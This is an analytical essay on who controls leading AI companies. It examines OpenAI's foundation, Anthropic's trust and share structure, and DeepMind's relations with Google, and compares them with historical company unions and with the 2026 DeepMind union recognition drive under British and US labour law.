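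The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the two. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt a release as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

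However, the same people can sit on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company they were supposed to supervise. Both attorneys general required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. California also required yearly training, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide, to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

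The foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its board decides to. The foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its rights. The notice gives the state time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and to go to court, but not a veto. The time matters because a finished corporate deal is very hard to undo.

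Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooked the non-profit directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, but their defeat supports his larger point. The strongest evidence against his view would be a case in which the committee stopped a release that management wanted. The new rules would not prevent another staff revolt, but they would give the directors a better legal argument during one, and the attorneys general would be watching.

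A stock-market listing could bring a different kind of pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the same step, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Critics pointed out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on the federal securities regulator to act. This arrangement lets the foundation stay in charge if it sells shares to pay for its charitable work, but investors would be buying into a company whose controlling body might have no money at risk.

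By the end of September Altman had changed course. He said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because shareholders' expectations might push it to put safety second (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026)). He raised this concern even though OpenAI's directors must already ignore shareholders when they decide on safety. OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who could exert similar pressure.

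### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing but lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. They elected their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

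Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. By then the trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so buyers of ordinary shares can't outvote them on these matters even by voting together.

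The trustees elect three of the seven directors on their own. They also nominate a fourth, which would make a majority, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells an Associated Press report. Its members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, so that power allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits the trust.

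Anthropic's trustees can't themselves dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They need four of the board's seven votes. They can fill three seats with people who agree with them, but the three directors whom the founders elect would presumably support Amodei, so the seventh would decide. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, but if the seventh director backed Amodei, the trustees could not replace that director without the consent of a committee on which Amodei's sister sits. The trust can therefore remove a chief executive if a director acceptable to both sides agrees, but probably not on its own.

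Stockholders can also change the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority could amend it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe, which is reasonable for an untested arrangement whose trustees might prove incompetent. The listing added another special class of stock, Class E, which goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes on only a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by an independent writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

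If he is right, Anthropic has a formal procedure for what OpenAI's staff had to improvise. The founders would need the employees' help, so employees who trusted the trustees more than the founders could protect the trust by refusing. This gives employees influence, though much less than workers have in some European countries, where they can elect directors. Their shares may affect how they use it. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and the value of the rest will rise or fall every day with investors' opinion of what the trustees do.

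The trust fills its own vacancies in consultation with Anthropic, which is co-optation in the older, neutral sense of members choosing new members. Its chair, the global-health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

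His criticism is fair, but it is not clear how much it matters. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former Federal Reserve chair knows a good deal about institutions that have to resist pressure. Still, somebody has to notice when the directors are accepting a weak safety argument. Without a specialist of their own, the trustees may have to rely on the company's explanation.

| | OpenAI's foundation | Anthropic's trust |
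|---|---|---|
| Directors it elects | All of them | Four of seven, one only with a committee's consent |
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Managers among its members | Altman | None |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | Only through the directors it elects |
| Who could override it | Its own board can give up its rights, after notice to California | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

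The general public can't sue to make Anthropic keep to its purpose. Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how its directors have balanced profit and public benefit, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion, so the listing means many more people can afford the stake needed to sue. Winning would still be difficult, because informed directors without a conflict of interest have met their duty unless no person of sound judgement would have approved the decision.

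That duty protects directors who want to refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Twitter. Its directors could hardly reject Elon Musk's offer once it was far above their advisers' valuation of the company, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have asked whether he was the right owner. A Cornell professor quoted in the same report says the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

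A pause could be very costly for Anthropic, which has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Shareholders without votes can't force the company to grow, but it must pay its suppliers whatever the trustees think. Its cash in September and the money from the share sales come to roughly $237 billion. That is more than three times the $70 billion due within twelve months, so Anthropic could afford a pause of some months. But it is only about a quarter of the total commitments, so the company might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

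On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems, and said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' voting share makes this promise easier to keep because investors can't replace them for keeping it, but it also means outsiders would have trouble holding them to it. The share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the public depends at least as much on the founders as on the trustees.

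### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders sought a similar arrangement for years but didn't get one. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to their request for an ethics board but never said who sat on it. The Economist's sister magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement to put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under that board's control.

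The founders then asked for a separate legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. According to the Journal, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

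In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, and gave it a budget and the freedom to publish. The panel produced two annual reports, parts of which were critical. Google announced in November 2018 that it was taking over the health team, and the panel closed.

Google had a reasonable case against giving DeepMind independence. It had bought the company and was covering its losses, which reached about £477 million in 2019, and few owners would hand control of the results to people they could not dismiss. Independence would also have given considerable power to DeepMind's executives, whom the public had not chosen either.

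DeepMind's founders also asked Google for independence too late. Their bargaining power was greatest in 2014, before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but Google owned the code and the computers. Anthropic's founders wrote their trust into the company's charter while they still controlled the company and investors were eager to invest. Google could refuse DeepMind's request without anyone's permission, whereas OpenAI could not safely restructure without satisfying two attorneys general.

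In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of both. He now has more influence over Google's AI than he had as head of DeepMind alone, but Google can dismiss him.

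## Company unions and compromised works councils in other industries

The councils and trusts at AI companies are only a few years old, and nobody yet knows how most of them will turn out. Employers in mining, pharmacy and engineering have dealt with staff representatives for much longer, and court records show what some of them did. Some set up their own staff body in place of a union (substitution). Boots, a British pharmacy chain, signed an agreement with a friendly association that kept an independent union out (pre-emption). Volkswagen and Siemens secretly paid people on the employees' side (reward).

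### The Rockefeller plan

In September 1913 coal miners in southern Colorado went on strike, mainly to make their employers recognise the United Mine Workers. The following April, state militiamen and company guards attacked the strikers' tent colony at Ludlow, and about 20 people died, including women and children. The largest employer was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, and much of the public blamed its chief stockholder, John D. Rockefeller Jr.

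Rockefeller did not recognise the union. In 1915 he introduced an employee representation plan, on the advice of William Mackenzie King, a labour expert who later became prime minister of Canada. The miners elected representatives, who sat with managers on joint committees, and a written constitution listed what the company owed its workers. According to a column published by the Maine AFL-CIO, a union federation, the committees gave workers a voice on safety and some other matters, such as piece rates. *Representation and Rebellion* (Rees, 2010) describes how companies around the world copied the plan.

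*The Employee Representation Plan*, an online history, cites transcripts of meetings between managers and representatives as evidence that Rockefeller and his staff took the plan seriously. Ben Selekman and Mary Van Kleeck, who studied the mines for the Russell Sage Foundation, reported in 1924 that the plan had improved living conditions and helped to settle grievances. But they also found that most miners regarded it with apathy or suspicion, largely because it had no power over wages. The company had major strikes in 1919, 1927 and 1933, the year the United Mine Workers finally organised the mines. By then the miners had gone 18 years without the union they had struck for, though unions were losing members in much of American industry for part of that time. At the company's steel mill, the plan lasted until 1942.

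### The American ban

Over the next 20 years, such plans enrolled two million or more American workers, according to *The Case for the Company Union* (Kaufman, 2000). Federal labour boards imposed many of them during the First World War. Another wave followed in 1933, when a new law promised workers the right to organise and employers hurried to offer an alternative. At the Greyhound bus company, the manager in charge of setting up an association wrote that it was in the company's interest to pick committee members who "will not be radical".

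Senator Robert Wagner argued that company unions were the greatest obstacle to real collective bargaining, because a representative who is subservient to the employer can't act freely for the employees. His National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbade employers to "dominate or interfere with" the creation or running of a labour organisation, or to support one financially or otherwise. An employer therefore violates this provision, section 8(a)(2), only if the body is a labour organisation and the employer has dominated, interfered with or supported it.

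*Electromation, Inc* (1992) explains both elements in full. It is a ruling by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act. Electromation made electrical components in Elkhart, Indiana, and had about 200 employees and no union. In late 1988 it was losing money, so it cut its attendance bonus and gave one-off payments instead of a pay rise. After 68 employees signed a petition against the new attendance policy, the company's president, John Howard, proposed "action committees" on five subjects, including absenteeism, the attendance bonus and pay progression. He later admitted that the employees' reaction was "not positive", but they accepted because he had told them that the company couldn't put things back as they were.

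Management wrote each committee's goals, limited its membership to six employees plus one or two managers, and let nobody join more than one. Employees volunteered on sign-up sheets and met on paid time. The attendance bonus committee's members drafted a proposal, but the company's controller, who also sat on the committee, rejected it as too expensive. They then drafted a cheaper one, which he accepted. That proposal never reached Howard, because in February 1989 the Teamsters union asked for recognition and management withdrew from the committees.

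The Board held that a body is a labour organisation if employees take part in it and it exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. It doesn't need officers, dues or a constitution. "Dealing" means that employees make proposals and management considers them, or appears to, so a suggestion box doesn't count. For a representation committee, the Board also looked for evidence that the members spoke for other employees. Electromation had expected its volunteers to collect their colleagues' ideas, which was enough to show this.

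The Board holds that an employer dominates such a body when management creates it, decides its structure and function, and can end it at will. The employer need not be hostile to unions. Electromation broke the law even though it apparently knew of no union activity when it formed the committees. Employees' approval does not make a dominated body legal either. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld an order to close a committee at the Newport News shipyard, although the workers seemed content with it. Paying members for their time is not illegal in itself, but Electromation was paying for a body it controlled, and was in effect bargaining with itself.

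The Board ordered the company to close the committees, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1994. By then the Teamsters had won a new election at the plant and signed a contract (Multinational Monitor, 1993).

The ruling left open whether an employer may run a committee that deals only with quality or efficiency. A staff panel at an AI company that discussed only model safety might well fall outside the ban too, because the act concerns pay, hours and conditions of work. Management could then create the panel, choose its subjects and close it at will.

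### Boots and the pharmacists

British law doesn't ban company unions, but it treats a union as independent only if no employer dominates or controls it and it is not vulnerable to interference from one. An independent union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition if enough workers support it.

Under the procedure, the Committee had to turn down an application if the employer already recognised another union for any of the same workers. The rule stopped two unions from fighting over one workforce, a sensible aim, but it applied even when the recognised union was not independent. Bogg and Dukes recall in *Article 11 ECHR and the Right to Collective Bargaining* that the labour lawyer Keith Ewing had pointed out this problem when the procedure was new.

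In 2012, after the Pharmacists' Defence Association Union (PDAU) had asked Boots for recognition to negotiate for its pharmacists, Boots signed an agreement with the Boots Pharmacists' Association, which was not independent. According to the PDAU's parent body, the PDA, the agreement forbade any negotiation on pay and other terms of employment. By recognising the association, Boots could keep out the PDAU, which wanted to negotiate pay. Appeal judges later described this as Boots's purpose, according to The Pharmacist.

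In January 2013 the Central Arbitration Committee decided that it could hear the union's application anyway. Boots challenged the decision in the High Court and won in 2014. The union appealed, arguing that the block violated the right to freedom of association under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal ruled for Boots on 10 February 2017. It found no violation because any pharmacist covered by the agreement could apply to end the recognition of the rival association, even though the PDAU could not. The judges added that Boots might have won only a "short-term victory". Boots told Chemist+Druggist that it would continue working with the association to create "the best working environment".

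Six pharmacists, represented by the PDAU, applied in July 2017 to have the association derecognised. Boots then argued that senior managers should have a vote. According to the PDA Union's *Boots lose legal argument* (2018), neither Boots nor the association could produce clear documents showing whom their agreement covered, which suggests that they had not used it much. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Determination of the Ballot Constituency* (2018) excluded the senior managers from the ballot. The pharmacists voted in spring 2018 to end the association's recognition. The PDAU won a second ballot the following year, and Boots had to recognise it. The 2012 agreement had kept the union out for about seven years and cost Boots little beyond legal fees.

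### Volkswagen's bonuses

German employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and consultation, and management needs its consent on some subjects. In large companies, employees also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. An employer can't legally replace these bodies with its own or remove them by agreement, so an employer that wants a compliant works council has to influence the people on it. To prevent this, the law makes the office unpaid. Councillors keep the salary of their ordinary job, and the employer may not favour or penalise them.

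Klaus Volkert led Volkswagen's works council and also represented employees on the supervisory board. A company commission set works councillors' pay and put Volkert in the second-highest salary group. Peter Hartz, the personnel director, bypassed the commission by giving him special bonuses, which totalled nearly €2 million over about ten years. Volkswagen also paid for some labour leaders to take exotic trips and visit prostitutes. The bonuses were meant to keep Volkert and other union representatives voting with management on strategic decisions, according to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*.

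The affair came to light in June 2005. Hartz faced 44 counts of breach of trust and admitted approving the payments (DW's *VW Verdict*). In 2007 he received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. In February 2008 a court in Braunschweig sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison for inciting and assisting the breach of trust, among other offences. Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, a personnel manager, got a one-year suspended sentence. According to the presiding judge, quoted in Just Auto, Volkert knew that he received the money only because he was on the works council and that it reached him outside the regular channels. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Volkert's appeal in 2009.

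These convictions concerned company money, so we can't tell from them which decisions, if any, the bonuses changed. Volkert had also achieved a lot for his members. In 1993, while he led the council, Volkswagen agreed to a four-day week instead of dismissing about 30,000 people. A representative who takes money can still win important concessions, and employees may never find out which others he didn't press for.

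The rule on pay is hard to apply even for an honest company. A councillor who has worked full-time for the council for 15 years no longer has an ordinary job, so the employer has to guess what career she would otherwise have had. A generous guess can be a favour or a mistake. In January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of four current or former Volkswagen managers accused of overpaying works councillors, according to Conventus Law.

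### Siemens and the AUB

Siemens used both reward and substitution. In 1988 all the employee representatives on its supervisory board belonged to IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. Some of the company's most senior people began planning to change that by altering who sat on the works councils. They turned to Wilhelm Schelsky, who chaired the works council in Erlangen and led the Association of Independent Employees (AUB), a small rival to IG Metall.

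According to the trial court's findings, as set out by the Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2010), Siemens and Schelsky agreed in 1990 that he would leave the company and build up the AUB with Siemens's money, and that Siemens would supply staff for the AUB's office. Schelsky would persuade personnel managers to pick suitable employees as AUB candidates and let them know that standing for election would help their careers. To hide the payments, he billed for consultancy and training that he never provided.

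| Period | Who paid Schelsky's bills | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1995 | A property company, which passed the cost on to Siemens | 8.5 million marks (about €4.3 million) |
| 1995 to 2000 | A Siemens leasing subsidiary | 17.7 million marks (about €9 million) |
| 2001 to 2006 | Siemens's automation division | €30.3 million before tax, in 44 invoices |

The payments totalled about €44 million. In 1998 the head of the leasing subsidiary objected, saying he no longer wanted this "Schweinkram", or filth, in his accounts, but a member of the central board had the payments continue. From 2001 the invoices went to the home address of Johannes Feldmayer, a divisional executive who later joined the central board himself. Internal auditors queried the invoices at the end of 2005, but Feldmayer got them to drop the matter.

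The effects are easier to see at Siemens than at Volkswagen. The AUB could not have survived without Siemens's money. Where the AUB had seats on a works council, Siemens reached many agreements that brought it considerable economic advantages.

In November 2008 a court in Nuremberg gave Feldmayer a suspended two-year sentence and a fine of €28,800, and sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison (DW's *Siemens Sentenced* (2008)). The Local reported that Feldmayer had told the court he thought the money was for administrative work and building up business locations, not for influencing works council elections. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice upheld Schelsky's convictions for fraud and tax offences but set aside his sentence and ordered the lower court to decide it again. It also held that an employer commits an offence by secretly paying for one list of candidates to campaign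 harder than the list otherwise could. But it doubted that this was a breach of trust towards Siemens, because the election law protects voters' freedom, not the company's assets.

### The case for company unions

Non-union representation has serious defenders. The economist Bruce Kaufman argues that the American plans did more good than harm before 1935, for workers as well as employers, and that the ban was a mistake. He thinks it is fairest to judge them by the 1920s, when companies adopted them by choice rather than because of a government order or the threat of a union.

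His best evidence comes from William Leiserson, a labour arbitrator who openly sympathised with trade unions and had at first doubted the plans. By the late 1920s, Leiserson thought that unskilled and semi-skilled workers had recently gained more from the plans than from the unions. He reported that under most plans, especially at the beginning, workers won about two-thirds of the grievances they brought. When some employers became alarmed and tried to abolish their plans, workers went on strike to keep them. At Leeds & Northrup, an instrument manufacturer, employee delegates asked for old-age pensions in 1926, and the company introduced them the following year.

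Kaufman also cites elections that federal labour boards held between 1933 and 1935, in which one in three employees voted to keep the company's plan. He points out that the boards mostly intervened where there was already a serious dispute, so the plans probably had more support elsewhere.

This is good evidence that many workers valued the plans, and Leiserson is convincing because he would have preferred a different answer. But the unions he compared them with mostly organised skilled craftsmen and offered little to anybody else. The grievance figures count only the complaints that workers dared to bring. The historian Sanford Jacoby, whom Kaufman quotes and disputes, writes that workers tended to stick to subjects such as safety because they feared reprisals from supervisors. And two-thirds of the employees in those elections did not choose the company's plan.

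The plans' achievements depended on the employer continuing to want its workers' goodwill. Many of the companies in Kaufman's account kept paying high wages well into the Depression, at great expense, and then cut them from the autumn of 1931. A plan with no money or staff of its own could do little to prevent the cuts. Still, the ban also closed bodies that employees had found useful, including the one at Leeds & Northrup, and in many workplaces no union replaced them. An employee at an AI company without a union might reasonably prefer a council created by management to no representation.

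### Signs of domination

Elections are a weak sign of independence. Colorado's miners elected their representatives, and Siemens employees voted for AUB candidates in real elections without knowing who had paid for the campaign. Workers' approval isn't reliable either, since they may like a body because it settles small complaints, even if it is useless in a large dispute.

A more informative test is whether the body could continue if the employer stopped helping it. The AUB could not, and two of Electromation's four working committees stopped meeting when the managers withdrew. Employer funding isn't always a bad sign, though. German law requires employers to pay their works council's costs, which is safe enough because they can't stop paying when the council displeases them. English courts similarly judge a union's independence by whether the employer is in a position to interfere with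 it, even if the employer never has and probably never will.

The subjects that a body may not discuss are also revealing. Pay mattered most to both the miners and the pharmacists, but their representatives had no power over it. Like the farmers' soil associations in the Tennessee Valley, these representatives carried out tasks but made few decisions. At an AI company, the excluded subject might be whether to release a model.

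Secret payments are close to conclusive evidence that an employer has compromised a representative. Volkswagen and Siemens both hid theirs, and a bonus that a representative's voters would have approved of wouldn't have needed a sham invoice. Timing is weaker evidence. It is suspicious when an employer signs an agreement just after an independent union has asked for talks, as Boots did. But Electromation controlled its committees even though it had set them up before it heard from a union.

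Finally, it matters whether employees can replace the body or take it over. Boots pharmacists needed two court cases, a formal application and a ballot to remove theirs. At United States Steel, management set up representation plans in the early 1930s to keep unions out. Some elected representatives began working with a union instead, and the company recognised it in 1937. Hogler (1999) concludes in *Changing forms of workplace representation* that the company's own plans provided the means of unionising it.

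## Union recognition and staff petitions at AI companies

No leading AI laboratory has recognised a union. Employees who want to change a decision have mostly used petitions instead. A 2018 petition at Google succeeded, and what happened afterwards helps explain why some of the company's London staff now want a union.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June the head of Google's cloud division told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within a week Google published its AI principles, which included a promise not to build weapons.

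The petition led Google's management to give up Maven work it wanted, which leaked emails showed people at the company had expected to grow to as much as $250 million a year. It apparently didn't change what the Pentagon did. The programme carried on with other contractors, and according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

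Google later made such campaigns harder to run. In August 2019 it told employees to spend working time on their jobs rather than arguing about politics, and said moderators would watch its internal forums. In November it cut its weekly all-staff meeting to once a month and dismissed four employees who had been active in protests. Google said they had broken its data-security rules, while they said it was punishing them for organising. The company had some reason to want calmer forums, because staff were quarrelling on the message boards they used for work. But staff could also spread petitions on those boards, and executives had to answer questions in front of everyone at the meetings.

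Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025. The signatories had won a company policy, which management could change without asking them. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), but Google kept it. The company also accepted that it had no right to veto how the government uses the technology, as Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays. Executives who came to agree with their staff could therefore do little about a particular use, short of ending the contract.

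Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 people who had protested against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government.

### The DeepMind drive

In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. On 5 May the CWU announced that it and a larger union, Unite, had written to Google asking to represent at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The unions gave management ten working days to answer. The workers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore its promise about weapons, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

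In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind developer said that two earlier petitions had each gathered hundreds of signatures. The developer said management ignored them and answered questions at staff meetings with "non-answers that the corporate comms team had come up with".

The 98% figure is weak evidence of support among staff as a whole, because only CWU members voted and the union did not say how many there were. Google replied, correctly, that there had been "no vote to unionize". Union members are not a random sample of staff. At Rockstar Games' British studios, union members campaigned hard, but 75.3% of voters rejected recognition in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

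Google turned down the request in a letter of 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that the offer allowed 20 working days for talks, extendable by agreement, and delayed any legal process that could force recognition. The CWU presented the same offer as good news in a statement headed *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The 20 working days would have run out in June, but the unions did not apply to the Central Arbitration Committee until 12 November.

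Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays the two sides' differing accounts of the intervening months. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had sent human resources staff, "who dealt with it as an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. Companies normally send human resources staff to such meetings, but those staff presumably had no authority to discuss a contract with the Pentagon.

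On 1 December Steinhorn still described the ballot as coming soon, and no date was public. Reports differ on how many people could vote. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 in London. If the unions and Google can't agree on which workers belong to the bargaining unit, the Central Arbitration Committee will decide, so the final number may match neither report. The Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same unions against Google UK and lists neither a ballot nor a result, so it doesn't settle the date or the number of voters.

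Google has let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. Their agreement came on 2 November, three days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing. Stan (2026) writes in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. Because the agreement grants access but not recognition, it can't keep the other two unions out the way Boots's deal with its pharmacists' association did.

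### How many votes the union needs

Until April 2026, a union could win a recognition ballot only with a majority of the votes cast and yes votes from at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. In a unit of 1,200 workers, that meant at least 480 yes votes, so abstaining in effect helped the employer. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40% requirement, and a simple majority of votes cast has been enough since 6 April, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice.

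| Votes cast in a unit of 1,200 | Yes votes needed under the old rule | Yes votes needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 251 |
| 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 800 | 480 | 401 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 501 |

The 480-vote floor made a difference only when turnout was below 80%, or 960 people, because above that a majority was already more than 480. Organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped for a turnout of over half. Without the floor, if 601 people voted, 301 of them, a quarter of the unit, could win recognition for everyone. The union would then have a legal right to negotiate, but Google could fairly point out that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for it.

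The Act also made it easier to reach a ballot. A union no longer has to show that most of the unit would probably support recognition. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) gives the membership threshold as 10% of the unit, or 120 people out of 1,200. The government can lower this to 2%, or 24 people. If more than half the unit already belongs to the union, the Committee can order recognition without a ballot. The DeepMind organisers are preparing for a vote, so probably no more than half of their unit has joined.

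### Pay, hours and holidays

A victory would not oblige Google to discuss the military contracts. When the Committee orders recognition, the employer has to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to discuss more. Google pointed to this limit from the start, saying in a statement to AFP, carried by MoneyAM, that it had declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Employees say management now uses the limit as a legal argument. The unions' petition for recognition across Google UK also asked for bargaining on these three subjects, because the law can compel nothing more.

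British judges can read "pay, hours and holidays" fairly broadly. The airline Jet2, which the Central Arbitration Committee had made recognise a pilots' union, argued that it had to negotiate about rosters only in a few limited respects. The Court of Appeal ruled for the union in 2017 (Employment Cases Update, *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd*). But rosters are obviously connected with hours because they determine when pilots work, whereas a contract to supply Gemini to the Pentagon doesn't change when anyone in London works, what they earn or how much holiday they get. Even on the three compulsory subjects, Google would have to meet the union and follow a bargaining procedure, but could still refuse the union's requests.

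The right to refuse a project looks more like a term of employment, which could matter in a strike. British law protects a union from being sued for calling a strike only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, such as one about terms and conditions. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the Cup Final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. But in 1982 Lord Cross warned that unions can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to add a term about it to the contract.

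The DeepMind workers have considered a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini. A strike for the right to refuse projects would be more likely to have legal protection than a strike to end the military contracts. But that right might have little effect, because Google sells the same family of models to schools and armies. A researcher who improves Gemini may therefore help the military without joining a project she could refuse.

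Google has a reasonable argument about the contracts themselves, since elected governments decide what their armies may do and 1,200 researchers have no mandate to overrule them. A spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to support national security and opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the researchers want a say only over what their employer sells to the army, and voters didn't choose the Google executives who make that decision either.

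### What American law protects

Employees in the United States have some legal protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act, which bans company unions, also protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which generally means two or more employees acting together over something that affects them at work. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that, under the Act, a Baltimore employer could not dismiss seven men for walking out of a freezing-cold machine shop, although they had no union.

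The protection is weaker for employees who complain about what the company makes. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in North Carolina who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI researchers who say that their team has too few people to finish its tests are in a similar position to the men in the machine shop, but those who say only that the model is too dangerous to sell are closer to the technicians.

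The Act also leaves out supervisors, who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing other employees, and courts exclude managers who set company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided that the professors at Yeshiva University were managers, because in practice they ran its academic affairs. Most AI researchers would not fall into either group, but some of the most influential ones lead teams or help decide whether a model is ready for release. The more say safety staff have over a release, the more easily a company could argue that the law doesn't cover them.

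A recognised American union can bargain over more subjects than a British one that relies on an order from the Committee, because the Act covers wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The main limit comes from *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). The company cleaned a nursing home in Brooklyn, ended the contract after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed its 35 workers there. Their union wanted to bargain over the decision. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over whether to end the contract.

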